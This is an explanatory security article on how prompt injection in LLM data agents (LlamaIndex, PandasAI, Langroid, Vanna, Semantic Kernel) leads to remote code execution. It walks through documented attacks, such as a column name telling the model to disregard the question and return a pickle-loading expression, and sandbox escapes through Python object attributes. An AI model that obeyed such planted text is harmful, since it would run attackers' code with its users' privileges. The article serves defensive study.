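# Prompt injection that leads to code execution in LLM agents that write queries and dataframe code

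## What are agents that write executable queries, and where does untrusted text enter them?

A data agent is software that answers questions about data by writing a query or a short program and then running it. It uses a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, to write the code, and ordinary software, such as a database engine or a Python interpreter, to run it. Someone in a sales department can type a question in English and get back a figure or a chart without knowing any query language. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists commercial platforms that already offer this, including Databricks Genie, Snowflake Cortex and Google's BigQuery, as well as open-source systems such as DB-GPT and LAMBDA.

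A data agent's output goes to a machine that executes it, rather than to a person who reads it, as a chatbot's does. This is a security problem because the model may have worked from text that includes sentences an attacker wrote. Following one question from start to finish is the easiest way to see where those sentences enter.

### One question, from the user to the answer

Suppose a company keeps a table called `sales`, with columns for region, quarter and amount, and a manager asks "which region sold most last quarter?" The application builds a prompt, the text that the model will receive, from the developer's fixed instructions, a description of the table, usually a few sample rows, and the manager's question. The model replies with an executable query plan, meaning output that a machine can run. A component called the backend runs the plan and returns a result, say "North". Many systems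 then call the model a second time to turn the result into a sentence.

*Pandas Query Engine*, a documentation page for LlamaIndex, a library for building LLM applications, shows each of these steps. The tool it describes works on a dataframe, a table that a program holds in memory and handles through a library such as pandas. The prompt template first states that the model is working with a dataframe, then gives the first few rows, the instructions and the question. The instructions are to return only a pandas expression. In the toy example, the table lists three cities and the question is which has the highest population. The model writes one line of code that looks up the row with the largest figure, and Python evaluates it to get "Tokyo". In an optional second call, the model receives the question, the expression and the output, and writes the answer as a sentence.

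The danger arises when the tool passes the model's text to `eval`, a Python function that treats a string as code. Security engineers call such a point in a program a sink. `eval` can compute a maximum, but it can also evaluate an expression that reads a file or starts another program, with the permissions of the surrounding process. An attacker who can influence the string may therefore get remote code execution (RCE), the ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine. LlamaIndex warns of this at the top of the page and advises against using the tool in production without heavy sandboxing, which limits what the code can reach. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a CVE (a numbered public record of a software vulnerability) for this tool. The entry, *CVE-2023-39662* (2023), describes arbitrary code execution by a remote attacker and gives a severity of 9.8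 out of 10.

Some agents write and run code repeatedly. The reference page for LangChain's `create_pandas_dataframe_agent`, a similar tool in another library, describes an agent with a live Python session. The model writes code, receives the output and writes more code, for up to 15 rounds by default. To use the agent, a developer must switch on the `allow_dangerous_code` parameter.

### The forms a plan can take

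For a database, the usual plan is a statement in SQL, the standard language for querying tables. The manager's question might become:

```sql
SELECT region, SUM(amount) AS total
FROM sales
WHERE quarter = '2026-Q3'
GROUP BY region
ORDER BY total DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

For a dataframe, the model writes a pandas expression:

```python
df[df["quarter"] == "2026-Q3"].groupby("region")["amount"].sum().idxmax()
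```

A more cautious developer writes the query in advance and leaves a single gap:

```python
df.query("quarter == '{quarter}'").groupby("region")["amount"].sum().idxmax()
```

Here the model supplies only the missing value, `2026-Q3`, and the application pastes it into the template, which programmers call interpolation. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) mentions a similar design, a predefined SQL query with placeholders for the agent to fill.

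Often the figures do not sit in a tidy table at all. They may be scattered over several hundred PDF reports, and systems for analysing such collections tend to use a list of named operations, or operators. *The Design of an LLM-powered Unstructured Analytics System* (2024) describes Luna, the query service of the Aryn document-analysis system. In simplified notation, a plan in Luna's style would look like this:

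```json
[
  {"operator": "queryDatabase", "filter": {"quarter": "2026-Q3"}},
  {"operator": "groupByAggregate", "group": "region", "sum": "amount"},
  {"operator": "sort", "by": "amount", "order": "descending", "limit": 1}
]
```

The model writes a plan as a list. Luna validates the plan against a schema, checks that the fields in a filter exist in the data, rewrites clumsy plans, and compiles the result into Python, which then runs. The user can read, edit and rerun the Python.

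Some operators call a language model themselves. *Semantic Operators* (2024) presents LOTUS, whose operators take a condition in plain language ("the customer sounds angry") and work on tables that can mix ordinary columns with free text and images. *A Declarative System for Optimizing AI Workloads* (2024) presents Palimpzest, a similar system in which the programmer states the logic and the system chooses how to carry it out, trading quality against cost and running time. Both are tools for programmers, but *PalimpChat* (Liu, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2025) adds an LLM agent to Palimpzest so that non-programmers can build pipelines by chatting. The agent picks from a set of Python code templates and fills in the gaps, so it combines an operator list with an interpolation scheme. In a demonstration, it went through 11 scientific papers, kept those about colorectal cancer and extracted six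 public datasets, for about 35 cents.

### Why developers let a model write code

The alternative is to paste the whole table into the prompt and ask for the answer. This can work only for small tables, because a model accepts a limited amount of text at a time, called its context. Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Toward Real-World Table Agents*, put the usual limit at about 128,000 tokens (word fragments), though a few models accept one million or even ten million. At twenty tokens a row, a million tokens hold 50,000 rows, while one of Wang and colleagues' example tables has 30 million.

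Arithmetic is the other reason. A model that adds up a column by predicting digits can get the total slightly wrong, and a reader can't spot the error from the answer alone, whereas a database engine actually adds the rows. Tian and colleagues also cite experiments in which reordering a table's rows and columns, or transposing the table, made models' answers markedly worse. A total computed in SQL is the same in any order. A person who doubts the answer can also read the query.

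Designers also choose between languages mostly for accuracy and convenience. SQL suits databases, and models' training data includes a lot of it. Python can draw charts and handle messy spreadsheets. Small purpose-built languages are easier to trace step by step and can limit what a model can request, but models are less proficient in them. Luna's designers first gave the model the full set of low-level operators, found that it handled grouping badly, and switched to a simpler set. They also found that a short description and a few example values for each field gave the model enough context to plan.

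That last finding gives developers who want correct queries a good reason to show the model example values before it plans anything. But these values are data, so they may include untrusted content, meaning any text that an attacker could have written.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which text inside a prompt steers the model away from what the developer or user wanted. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the vulnerability to developers joining their own instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt, then treating the reply as if a robust boundary had separated the two. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* describes the two usual types. In direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the input field,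 and in indirect injection, the attacker hides them in content that the model will read, such as a web page or an email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues drop this distinction, which makes sense for their purposes, but it is useful for data agents because different people can carry out the two attacks.

A model can't simply ignore instructions that turn up in the data, mostly because it has no separate place to receive data. It gets one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. The LlamaIndex template puts the sample rows, the developer's instructions and the question in the same string, with short labels between them. LangChain's *create_spark_dataframe_agent*, for tables in the Spark data-processing system, has a template that runs together the table's first row, the question and the agent's notes on its earlier steps. With a parameterised database query, by contrast, the programmer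 sends the command and the value separately, and the engine never parses the value as a command. According to *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch et al., 2023, updated 2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, an LLM interprets all its inputs in the same way, so an imperative sentence on a web page that it is meant to summarise can act as an order.

Developers can mark which parts of a prompt are data and train models to prioritise the developer's instructions. Both measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but neither creates a boundary that the model must respect. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection. This is a judgement about how present models work, not a proof, but a developer who lets model output reach a sink would be unwise to assume it is wrong.

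### Where untrusted text gets in

Anything that reaches a prompt is a possible way in, and a data agent puts a lot into its prompts.

- The question itself. A malicious user can write whatever they like there. An honest user can also paste in text from an attacker's website without noticing what it contains, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out.
- Documents that the agent retrieves, such as reports, web pages and company policies. Wang and colleagues describe a forged policy file, made to look newer or more complete than the real one so that the agent prefers it.
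- Cells. The first rows often go into the planning prompt, and other cells can enter later. *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (2026) defines a semantic filter as the set of rows t for which M(t, e) = True, where M(t, e) is one call to the model with the contents of the row, the condition e and an instruction. Every row that the filter checks this way therefore enters a prompt while the plan is running. Joins spread text further. In the reference method that *Sema* (2026) gives for joining two tables, the model sees every pair of rows, so a planted row in one table meets every row of the other.
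- Column names. The model needs them to write a query at all, and in an uploaded spreadsheet they are whatever the sender typed.
- Schema comments and other metadata. Databases let people attach a description to a table or column, and these descriptions help a model a good deal when the column is called something like `amt_adj_2`. File names belong here too.
- Error messages. When a plan fails, the error text may go back to the model. A support thread on LlamaIndex's community site shows an error message standing where the query's output should be. Python errors often quote the value that caused the trouble: an attempt to convert a cell to a number can fail with a message that contains the cell.
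- Earlier query results. The output of the first query becomes part of the prompt for the second, or for the final answer.

The effect of untrusted text depends on when it reaches the model. Text that arrives before planning can alter the plan, and text in a result can alter the next plan if the agent writes another. If the model only has to phrase the answer, and nothing runs that answer as code, a planted instruction can distort little beyond the wording.

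### Who the attackers are

Wang and colleagues consider two types of adversary, a division that fits most attacks on data agents. The first is an outside contributor of data, such as a supplier or someone who edits a web page that the company collects. This person controls the contents of what they send, such as cells, column names, file names, or paragraphs in a document. They do not choose the question, and they normally see neither the answer nor the error messages. Their text has to work in a system they may never have used.

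The other adversary is a malicious user, or someone who has taken over a user's account. This person controls the question, sees the response, and can rephrase the question if an attack fails. The backend's permissions determine what they can gain. In many deployments, the agent connects to the database through one shared account that can read far more than any single user should, and code that runs on a server may reach files and passwords that no user should see.

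Wang and colleagues assume that neither attacker can change the model, the system's code, its policies or the database software, so every attack must arrive through the prompt or the uploaded data. The two attackers may work together, but most of the attacks in the study do not require it, because an honest employee triggers the outsider's text by asking an ordinary question. All six systems they tested were still vulnerable to some of the attacks.

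### A supplier's spreadsheet

The rest of this discussion uses one example. A supplier sends a retailer its quarterly spreadsheet, with columns for region, quarter, amount and notes. Most of the notes are remarks about deliveries, but the one in the third row is an instruction to an AI system to add one more operation to any code it writes for this table. The analyst who receives the file is honest and doesn't notice the instruction, because it runs past the visible edge of the cell or is in white type on a white background. The analyst uploads the file to the company's data agent and asks which region sold most last quarter.

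Wang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent reconciling figures reads a note in an adjustments column that contains an instruction to export the customer contact list. The supplier's note instead targets the agent's code.

The cell's position affects whether the note reaches the model. LangChain's pandas agent puts the first five rows into the prompt by default, so the model sees a note in the third row before it writes any code. A note in row 4,000 would reach it only if the generated code printed that row, or if an operator passed it to a model. If the model sees the note and treats it as one more delivery remark, the plan is the harmless expression above and the answer is "North". If it instead treats the note as part of the task, the plan contains both the sum and the supplier's extra operation, the backend runs both, and the analyst may still get "North" back.

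## How does a sentence in a table or document become code that runs?

The supplier's note does harm only if five steps happen in a row, and any of them can fail. The application copies the note into the prompt, the model follows it, the model writes working code for the extra operation, the library extracts that code from the reply, and Python runs it with enough permissions to do damage. LlamaIndex's Pandas Query Engine is a good system for tracing these steps because its prompt template and the code that handles the model's reply are public.

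### From the cell to the running program

The note first has to get into the prompt. LlamaIndex puts the printed result of `df.head()` into its template, which by default means the first five rows, so a note in the third row would be included. But pandas normally cuts any cell longer than 50 characters when it prints a table, so the model wouldn't see the end of a long instruction. pandas doesn't cut column names this way, and other libraries prepare their samples differently. PandasAI, an open-source library that also answers questions about dataframes, passes the model the question, the column headers and 5 to 10 rows, according to the *NL Layer* page of its documentation.

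The model then has to treat the note as an instruction rather than a remark about deliveries. LlamaIndex's template puts the rows before the developer's instructions and the question, so planted text may have to compete with later instructions. In *Safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* (2024), an advisory from the AI security company HiddenLayer, Leo Ring and Kasimir Schulz used planted text to tell the model to ignore all the instructions below it. The supplier asks only for one operation on top of whatever the analyst wants, so the model can satisfy the analyst, the developer and the supplier at once. Whether it does so depends on the model and the wording, and the supplier can't find out in advance without access to a similar system.

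Suppose the model complies. Its code must still work in the process that will run it. HiddenLayer points out that LlamaIndex makes the pandas library available under its usual abbreviation, `pd`, so an expression that spells out the full name would fail. A supplier who has never seen the retailer's system can guess such details, or can describe the operation in English and leave the model to write it correctly. LlamaIndex's instructions require a final line that `eval` can handle, which leaves room for other lines before it. The finished plan might have this shape, with a placeholder where the supplier's operation would go:

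```python
...  # the supplier's extra operation
df[df["quarter"] == "2026-Q3"].groupby("region")["amount"].sum().idxmax()
```

Next, the library extracts the code. Models often surround code with explanations, so LlamaIndex's output processor looks for the last block of code in the reply and drops the rest. If the model has refused in plain English, the reply isn't valid Python, so the parser raises an error and the attack stops. If the model writes the code but adds a warning that the table contains a suspicious instruction, the attack continues. The processor drops the warning with the other prose, and the analyst never sees it.

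Finally, LlamaIndex runs the code with two functions, `safe_exec` and `safe_eval`, which add checks to Python's own `exec` and `eval`. `exec` runs statements, and `eval` computes the value of a single expression. The processor runs everything except the last line with `safe_exec`, then evaluates the last line with `safe_eval` and returns its value as the answer. The supplier's operation therefore runs first and does not change the answer, which is still "North". A developer can turn on an option that prints the generated code, but an analyst who gets a plausible answer has little reason to read it.

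The supplier gains something only if the checks allow the operation and the process can reach something valuable, such as customer files, a database password or an outside network connection. The generated code runs with the application's privileges, so the operating system cannot distinguish lines the developer wrote from lines the model wrote.

### What pandas can do without any imports

Developers can try to prevent this by banning `import` statements or by permitting only data analysis libraries. LlamaIndex takes the second approach and refuses any import that isn't on its allowlist. The list contains three standard Python modules, for mathematics, times and dates, and six outside libraries. HiddenLayer objects to the inclusion of pandas among the six.

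pandas exists to move tables in and out of files and then compute with them, so some of its most ordinary functions can do damage. As HiddenLayer notes, `read_csv` can read arbitrary files on the machine and `to_csv` can write them (within the limits of the process's permissions). Several of the reading functions also accept a web address. This lets the generated code fetch the attacker's data, and it can leak the retailer's data too, because the requested address can itself contain text from the table.

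`read_pickle` is worse because opening a pickle file can amount to running a program. Pickle is Python's format for saving objects, and a pickle file can name functions for Python to call while rebuilding the object. The pandas documentation says that `read_pickle` accepts a URL and can return any object, and it warns against loading data from untrusted sources. A single call to a permitted function can therefore download and start an attacker's program.

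pandas can also evaluate strings as code. pandas warns that its `eval` function can run arbitrary code if a program passes user input to it, and the pandas page on `DataFrame.eval` repeats the warning. `DataFrame.query`, which selects rows that meet a condition, has the same weakness. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-12294 · Pandas+1 · Pandas+1* (2025) lists it as CVE-2024-9880, for versions up to 2.2.2 and one of the function's evaluation engines, with a severity of 8.4.

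People disagree about whether these are flaws in pandas. Snyk, which tracks vulnerabilities, doesn't count the behaviour of `query` as one because pandas makes no promise of security, though Snyk mentions reports of public web services that attackers could exploit through the function. Augspurger (2022), in *Security Issue*, a reply on the pandas developers' mailing list, similarly argued that `read_pickle` works as intended and that the documentation describes the risk. This position seems fair for a library whose usual user is an analyst running their own code, but it means that developers of data agents shouldn't wait for a pandas update to solve the problem.

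Another route uses no data function. Internal pandas modules import Python's `os` module, which can run system commands, and Python leaves an imported module reachable as an attribute of the module that imported it. Code can therefore start from the permitted name `pd` and follow attributes through pandas' internals to `os`, without containing the word `import`. The attacks on PandasAI and Langroid below both used versions of this route.

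### A hidden prompt in a column name

The case in HiddenLayer's advisory is the most similar of these to the supplier's spreadsheet, because the injection is indirect. The attacker publishes a dataframe on a website. It has one column with a single empty cell, and the column's name is a long sentence in which the attacker tells the model that there is no dataframe, that it should disregard the question, and that it should return a given expression word for word. When a victim loads the dataframe and asks anything about it, `head()` puts the column name in the prompt. The expression calls `read_pickle` on a web address. It passes the `safe_eval` check, and the pickle's code runs.

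Ring and Schulz found this in LlamaIndex version 0.10.29 and later, in a package that the company labels experimental, and HiddenLayer rated it 7.8 out of 10. They do not name a model or reproduce a reply, so the advisory shows that a column name can reach the pickle loader if a model copies out the expression, but not how many models would. The demonstration table would also look very odd to anyone who opened it. A supplier's spreadsheet full of genuine figures is much less conspicuous, although its instruction has to compete with a real table and a real question.

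LlamaIndex replied on 6 June 2024, the day of the report, that its policy exempts code in the experimental package from CVEs because the danger is known and the documentation has prominent warnings. HiddenLayer's advisory, published on 30 August, lists no patch. LlamaIndex once told readers that it had measures to "prevent arbitrary code execution", including a ban on private methods and a restricted set of global names, but the current page has a warning instead.

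### Attacks typed into the question

The cases in PandasAI, Langroid and Vanna all involve direct injection. Getting the model to comply is easier here, because developers build these tools to do what the user asks. Once the model has written the code, the library extracts and runs it just as it would if the instructions had come from the supplier's note. These cases are therefore good evidence about what happens to generated code, but poor evidence about how readily a model follows instructions in a cell.

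PandasAI's best-known vulnerability, CVE-2024-12366, affects version 2.4.3 and earlier. CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) explains that PandasAI implicitly trusted whatever code its agent generated. An attacker needed only access to the chat prompt. The report credits the discovery to Joe Lucas, Becca Lynch, Rich Harang, John Irwin and Kai Greshake of NVIDIA's AI red team.

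The team published two demonstrations that test different things. The first, in NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, is a prompt that had to get past several layers of an internal analytics workflow in turn. One part imitated the approval that a topic filter would give. Another shaped the two values that a preprocessing step extracted from the request, one for data and one for the type of plot. The data value contained a claim that somebody had already done the work, so the model need only return the snippet provided. The snippet broke out of the restrictions on Python and ran an encoded system command. NVIDIA describes this as a successful attack on LLM-generated code, but doesn't name the model.

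In the second demonstration, the team replaced the language model with a stub, a small class that returns the same fixed code whatever the question, and then asked for the top five countries by sales. The fixed code added an entry to a list of permitted attributes, then used that entry to reach a system command. With no model involved, the test isolates PandasAI's own checks and shows that they let the code through. They offer little protection because the code they inspect can edit them. This is a reasonable way to test a library, since nobody can guarantee what a model will write, but it can't show how often a real model would write such code.

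Repairing PandasAI took a long time. An outside researcher publicly reported an initial issue in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more in June 2024, and in July the maintainers released changes that blocked NVIDIA's demonstration attack. In November, NVIDIA sent an updated attack that bypassed those changes. By the time the CVE was published on 11 February 2025, PandasAI had added a security setting with three levels (standard, advanced and none) and a separate sandbox. According to NVIDIA, the maintainers also added an agent that uses an LLM to judge whether code is safe, but attackers may still be able to bypass it.

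Langroid, a Python framework for LLM applications, had a simpler flaw. Its `TableChatAgent`, which answers questions about tables, passed expressions to pandas' `eval`. In the example in Corgea's *Langroid has a Code Injection vulnerability in TableChatAgent*, which doesn't name a model, the attacker openly asks the agent to evaluate an expression that lists the files on the server. OSV's *Langroid has a Code Injection vulnerability in TableChatAgent* (2025) dates the advisory to 20 May 2025 and rates its severity 9.8. Positive Technologies' *Langroid · Langroid · CVE-2025-46724* lists versions before 0.53.15 as vulnerable. In 0.53.15, the maintainers made the agent sanitise its input by default and added warnings to the documentation.

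Attackers could bypass that fix too. Corgea's *Langroid has WAF Bypass Leading to RCE in TableChatAgent* describes a function in the new filter that returned "false" on bad input instead of raising an error, so the filter let the expression through. The filter also left some of Python's internal attributes accessible. The attack chained permitted dataframe methods so that one of them applied `eval` to a column name, which executed table metadata as code. This time the test used a real model, DeepSeek-V3. The request contained an instruction to call the evaluation tool with a given expression and a reassurance that the test was running in a controlled environment. The attack worked on versions up to 0.59.31, and Enginsight's *CVE-2026-25481* lists 0.59.32 as the patched version.

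A third Langroid advisory, published in 2026, covers configurations where the developer has set `full_eval=True`. Python's `eval` accepts two dictionaries of names that the code may use, one global and one local. Langroid emptied the local one, apparently to confine the code. But Python adds its built-in functions, including one that imports modules, to the global dictionary unless the programmer overrides them. The test in OffSeq's *Sandbox Escape to Remote Code Execution via Incomplete eval() Mitigation in TableChatAgent* again used a DeepSeek model. Its log records the tool call and confirms that the command created a file on the machine. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54769* (2026) lists 0.65.2 as the fixed version. These two tests are the clearest evidence in the group that a commercial model will pass an attacker's expression to a sink when a user tells it to, but neither measured how often this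 happens.

In Vanna, a library that turns questions into SQL, an injection can pass through one model call and take effect in the next. Vanna also had a charting feature, which was on by default. With charting on, the library prompts a model for SQL, runs the query, prompts a model for Python code that charts the result, and passes that code to `exec`. The charting prompt contains the user's question, the SQL, and the names and types of the result's columns.

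Natan Nehorai of the software company JFrog discovered the flaw, CVE-2024-5565. JFrog's *Vanna prompt injection RCE* (2024) rates its severity at 8.1, and JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) describes attempts to exploit it. When the researchers told the model to drop its instructions and laugh, it did, and the database rejected the laughter as a syntax error. The model's first reply had to be valid SQL, or the process would end before the charting step. SQL can return a fixed piece of text, so the researchers asked for a query that returned an instruction to put a line of Python at the start of every answer. The database accepted the query, which then appeared in the charting prompt. The model put the Python line above its chart code, and `exec` ran it, listing the files in the current directory.

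The researchers say that asking the model to add something was easier than getting it to abandon its guidelines, which also makes the supplier's modest note a plausible threat. Their attack was direct and used a real model, which they do not name, through Vanna's hosted service. An outsider who controlled only the data would probably have to put the injection in a column name, because the charting prompt includes column names but no cells. Tong Liu found the same flaw independently through the bug bounty platform Huntr. Vanna's maintainer responded with a guide to hardening installations, which helps only developers who follow it.

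### PandasAI since version 3

For anyone installing PandasAI now, its current behaviour matters more than its old CVE. In *Sinaptik AI PandasAI >= 3.0.0 Code Injection (CWE-94)*, a March 2026 submission to the vulnerability database VulDB, Eric-b (2026) claimed that version 3 had removed the checks that blocked dangerous imports, and that the sandbox meant to replace them is off by default. The import checks examined the abstract syntax tree (AST), the tree of expressions and operations that a parser builds from source code.

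PandasAI's *Migration Guide* lists the `security` setting and the setting for extra permitted libraries among the options that version 3 removed, and states that the sandbox now handles security. The documentation index describes sandboxed execution for the version 3 agent as optional. PandasAI's *Privacy & Security* shows that a developer has to install an additional package, have the container software Docker running, create and start a sandbox, and pass it in with the question. The migration guide's basic examples pass no sandbox, and the page on the natural-language layer says that the generated code "is then executed locally".

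The detail about the AST depends on the report that Eric-b's submission cites, YLChen-007's *Remote Code Execution via Default Insecure exec() in CodeExecutor*, which quotes the relevant code. The agent's `sandbox` parameter defaults to `None`, in which case the program runs code directly through Python's `exec` with every built-in function available. This agrees with the documentation, and it would be strange to remove a security setting if the old checks were still running. VulDB's entry lists the affected versions as "up to 3.0.0", whereas the submission lists 3.0.0 and later. The submission's range fits the account better, since version 2 still had some kind of checks.

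YLChen-007's test is weaker evidence than the analysis of the code. It ran against a server written to reproduce the vulnerable path, and the "prompt injection" was a chat message consisting of Python code. The report names no model, so the test confirms that `exec` runs whatever reaches it but doesn't show whether a model would write the code. The log shows the command running as root, the most powerful account on the machine, because the test server was running as root. YLChen-007 calls the flaw critical, but the public record, OpenCVE's *Sinaptik AI PandasAI Chat Message code_executor.py CodeExecutor.execute code injection* (2026), gives severity scores of 7.3 and 6.9 under two versions of the standard scoring system. It also reports that the vendor did not respond.

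PandasAI strongly recommends the sandbox for production systems, public applications, sensitive data and untrusted user input. Its explanation of the danger mentions only malicious users, so a developer whose users are all trusted employees, like the retailer's analyst, might conclude that an internal tool doesn't need the sandbox. If the developer passes in the sandbox, the supplier's operation runs in an offline container with limited access to files, but the shorter call from the migration guide runs it on the company's own machine with the application's permissions.

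## Can a model that fills in only one field still cause code to run?

It can, if the application pastes the field's value into source code and runs that code. PandasAI, Langroid and Vanna all accept whole expressions or programs from a model. Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building AI agents, was vulnerable even though the model supplied only a value for its searches, like the `2026-Q3` in the retailer's query template. Microsoft explains the flaw, CVE-2026-26030, in a May 2026 post, *When Prompts Become Shells*.

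### A hotel search with one blank

Microsoft's researchers built a small agent that finds hotels. It uses Semantic Kernel's in-memory vector store, which holds records in the program's memory instead of in a database. Each record in a vector store has an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for "somewhere quiet" can therefore find a hotel whose description says "peaceful".

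The model accesses the store indirectly, through a tool called `search_hotels` that has a parameter for the city. When a user types "Find hotels in Paris", the model calls the tool with `city="Paris"`. The framework filters the records by city, then compares embeddings to find the best matches.

The flaw was in the first of these steps. Semantic Kernel's default filter function pasted the city between two quotation marks in a line of Python:

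```python
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

A lambda is a small function without a name. This one takes a record, `x`, and returns true if the record's city is Paris. The framework passed the line to `eval`, which turned the text into a function, and the store used that function to select hotels. Microsoft's developers wrote the template, the hotel agent's developer chose the field name, and the model wrote only the word "Paris".

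Python relies on the quotation marks to tell where the city begins and ends. An honest user could break the search by asking about the Italian city of L'Aquila:

```python
lambda x: x.city == 'L'Aquila'
```

Python reads `'L'` as the complete city, can't parse the rest and raises a syntax error. Someone who knows the template can choose a value that leaves valid code after the quotation mark. Suppose the model sends `Paris' or 'a' == 'a` as the city. The line becomes:

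```python
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris' or 'a' == 'a'
```

The second condition is always true, so the filter accepts every hotel. This does no damage, but Python has evaluated part of a city's name as an expression. An attacker could replace that expression with one that calls a function. Python evaluates what follows `or` only when the first comparison is false, so the attack in Microsoft's post left the city empty so that no ordinary record would match.

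This is SQL injection with Python in place of SQL, except that the attacker has to get the model to fill in the field. The researchers told the model to run a hotel search with their malicious value, and it did. Their code opened the Windows calculator, a common harmless way to prove that an attacker can start programs. They don't name the local model they used or give a success rate.

### Why the three protections failed

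Semantic Kernel's developers expected that someone might inject code into a filter. Before running the filter, the framework parsed it into an abstract syntax tree and checked the tree.

One check required the text to be a lambda, which kept out import statements and class definitions. But it tested only the outermost node of the syntax tree, so an injected expression in the lambda's body still passed.

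The framework also searched the tree for forbidden names, such as `eval`, `exec` and `open`. The researchers' code instead used names that the developers had left off the list, including the method that loads a module and the one that runs a system command. Adding those names would have stopped this attack, but Python has many ways to perform the same operations, and an attacker needs only one that isn't on the list.

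The search had another gap, which the researchers noticed but didn't use. It checked bare names and attributes (names after a dot) but not names inside square brackets. Microsoft's illustration is slightly imprecise, because brackets in Python look up items in a container and can't replace the dot on every object. But they work on dictionaries, and Python keeps the contents of its modules in dictionaries.

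Finally, Semantic Kernel removed Python's built-in functions before it ran the filter. Langroid had tried something similar but emptied the wrong dictionary. In Semantic Kernel the removal worked, so a filter could no longer call `open` by name. But the filter could still reach other code, because every Python value links to its class, and classes link to other classes. The researchers started from an empty tuple, which Python can create from a pair of parentheses, and followed the links to an internal class that imports modules. They used it to load `os` and run their command. Removing a function's name doesn't remove the function from memory, and code that can follow links between objects may still find it, or an equivalent, by another path.

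### What the fix removes

Microsoft describes a fix with four layers. The most important is an allowlist of the kinds of node that may appear in the filter's syntax tree, such as comparisons, boolean logic, arithmetic and literal values. The validator rejects everything else, including constructs its developers never considered. A second allowlist covers function calls, so a filter can't call a module loader even if it obtains a reference to one. The third layer blocks the attributes that lead from a value to its class and onward, which is the path the researchers followed. The fourth allows only the lambda's parameter, `x`, as a bare name, so a filter can't refer to `os`, `eval` or `type`.

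These layers prevent code execution, but going by Microsoft's description, they would still accept the harmless example above, `x.city == 'Paris' or 'a' == 'a'`, because it contains only comparisons, boolean logic, literals and the parameter `x`. A planted value could therefore change which records a search returns. The damage would usually be limited, because Semantic Kernel requires a record to pass every filter, so a separate filter written by the developer would still apply.

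A further change deals with the quotation marks themselves. In Microsoft's source code as it stood in April 2026, the default filter function passes the value through `repr`, which writes a Python value as a literal and handles any quotation marks inside it. The odd city now produces this:

```python
lambda x: x.city == "Paris' or 'a' == 'a"
```

With `repr`, Python compares each hotel's city with one long string and finds no match. City names that contain an apostrophe, such as L'Aquila, also work. For the text and numbers that a model sends in a tool call, this change closes the injection point, whereas the four layers limit what injected code can do. The layers are still useful because some applications accept complete filter strings from users, and `repr` doesn't make those safe.

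Microsoft tells users to upgrade to version 1.39.4 or later, but the protections seem to have arrived over several releases. The security company Miggo examined the 1.39.4 patch and found a new set of blocked attribute names, only one of the four layers. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) describes the patch in the same way. According to release notes on NewReleases, which tracks software updates, version 1.39.2 "inversed the filter logic", which could well be the move from a blocklist to an allowlist. Microsoft's list of code changes (2026) includes another refinement of the same filter on 12 March, the day before the developers prepared version 1.41.0. Anyone upgrading therefore has good reason to choose a version newer than 1.39.4.

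### Which systems were exposed, and how serious was it?

An application was exposed if it ran a vulnerable Python version, used the in-memory store for its search tool with the default filter, and gave an attacker a way to influence the model's input. An application with a custom filter function was not exposed to this flaw, although that function could contain the same mistake.

The attack could in principle be indirect. Suppose the retailer's agent reads the supplier's note and can then search other records by region. The supplier could use the note to request a search for a "region" that is actually a string of Python. The model would have to accept that string as a region name and copy it accurately, because of a note that the analyst never mentioned. Microsoft's post doesn't test this, since its demonstration is direct, like those for PandasAI and Langroid.

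Public records disagree slightly about the severity under CVSS, the standard scoring system. MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) gives 10, the maximum. Microsoft's own record, *GitHub: CVE-2026-26030* (2026), gives 9.9, as does CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), from Croatia's computer emergency team. All three make the same underlying judgements, including that the attacker needs a low level of privilege, such as an ordinary account. For this combination, the formula adds an impact score of about 6.05 to an exploitability score of about 3.11, multiplies the sum by 1.08 and rounds up:

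1.08 × (6.05 + 3.11) ≈ 9.89, which rounds up to 9.9.

A score of 10 would be correct if the attacker needed no account, so MITRE's figure doesn't match its own inputs. The confusion is understandable, because Microsoft states in one answer in its record that any authenticated attacker could trigger the flaw, and in another that the attacker need not sign in. Whether an attacker must sign in depends on the application, and a hotel chatbot on a public website may not require a login.

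Both scores measure how easy it is to attack an exposed system and how much damage an attack could do, but not how many systems are exposed or whether anyone will attack them. Microsoft rated exploitation unlikely and listed no known exploitation in its record, published on 10 March 2026. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also listed no exploitation in an assessment it added to the MITRE record in February. It judged that attackers couldn't easily automate an attack, but that a successful one would give them total control.

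The low likelihood is plausible because Microsoft's documentation recommends the in-memory store for prototypes and for work that needs fast access, and the security advisory suggests avoiding it in production. Semantic Kernel has more than 27,000 stars on GitHub, but that is weak evidence of how many live services use this one component. However, Microsoft's March record describes an attacker who sends a crafted filter to an application that accepts filter strings, and it doesn't mention a language model. The hotel finder, which offers users only a chat box, was also exposed. If the assessors considered only applications that accept filter strings, they may have underestimated how many systems an attacker could reach.

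Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030*, a later page from a cloud security company, reports that nobody has confirmed an attack in the wild, although exploit code is public. It also reports that the flaw isn't in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Wiz generated the page with AI, so it is weaker evidence than CISA's own entry, but the two agree. Microsoft has released the hotel finder as a hacking exercise, which makes the technique easier to learn.

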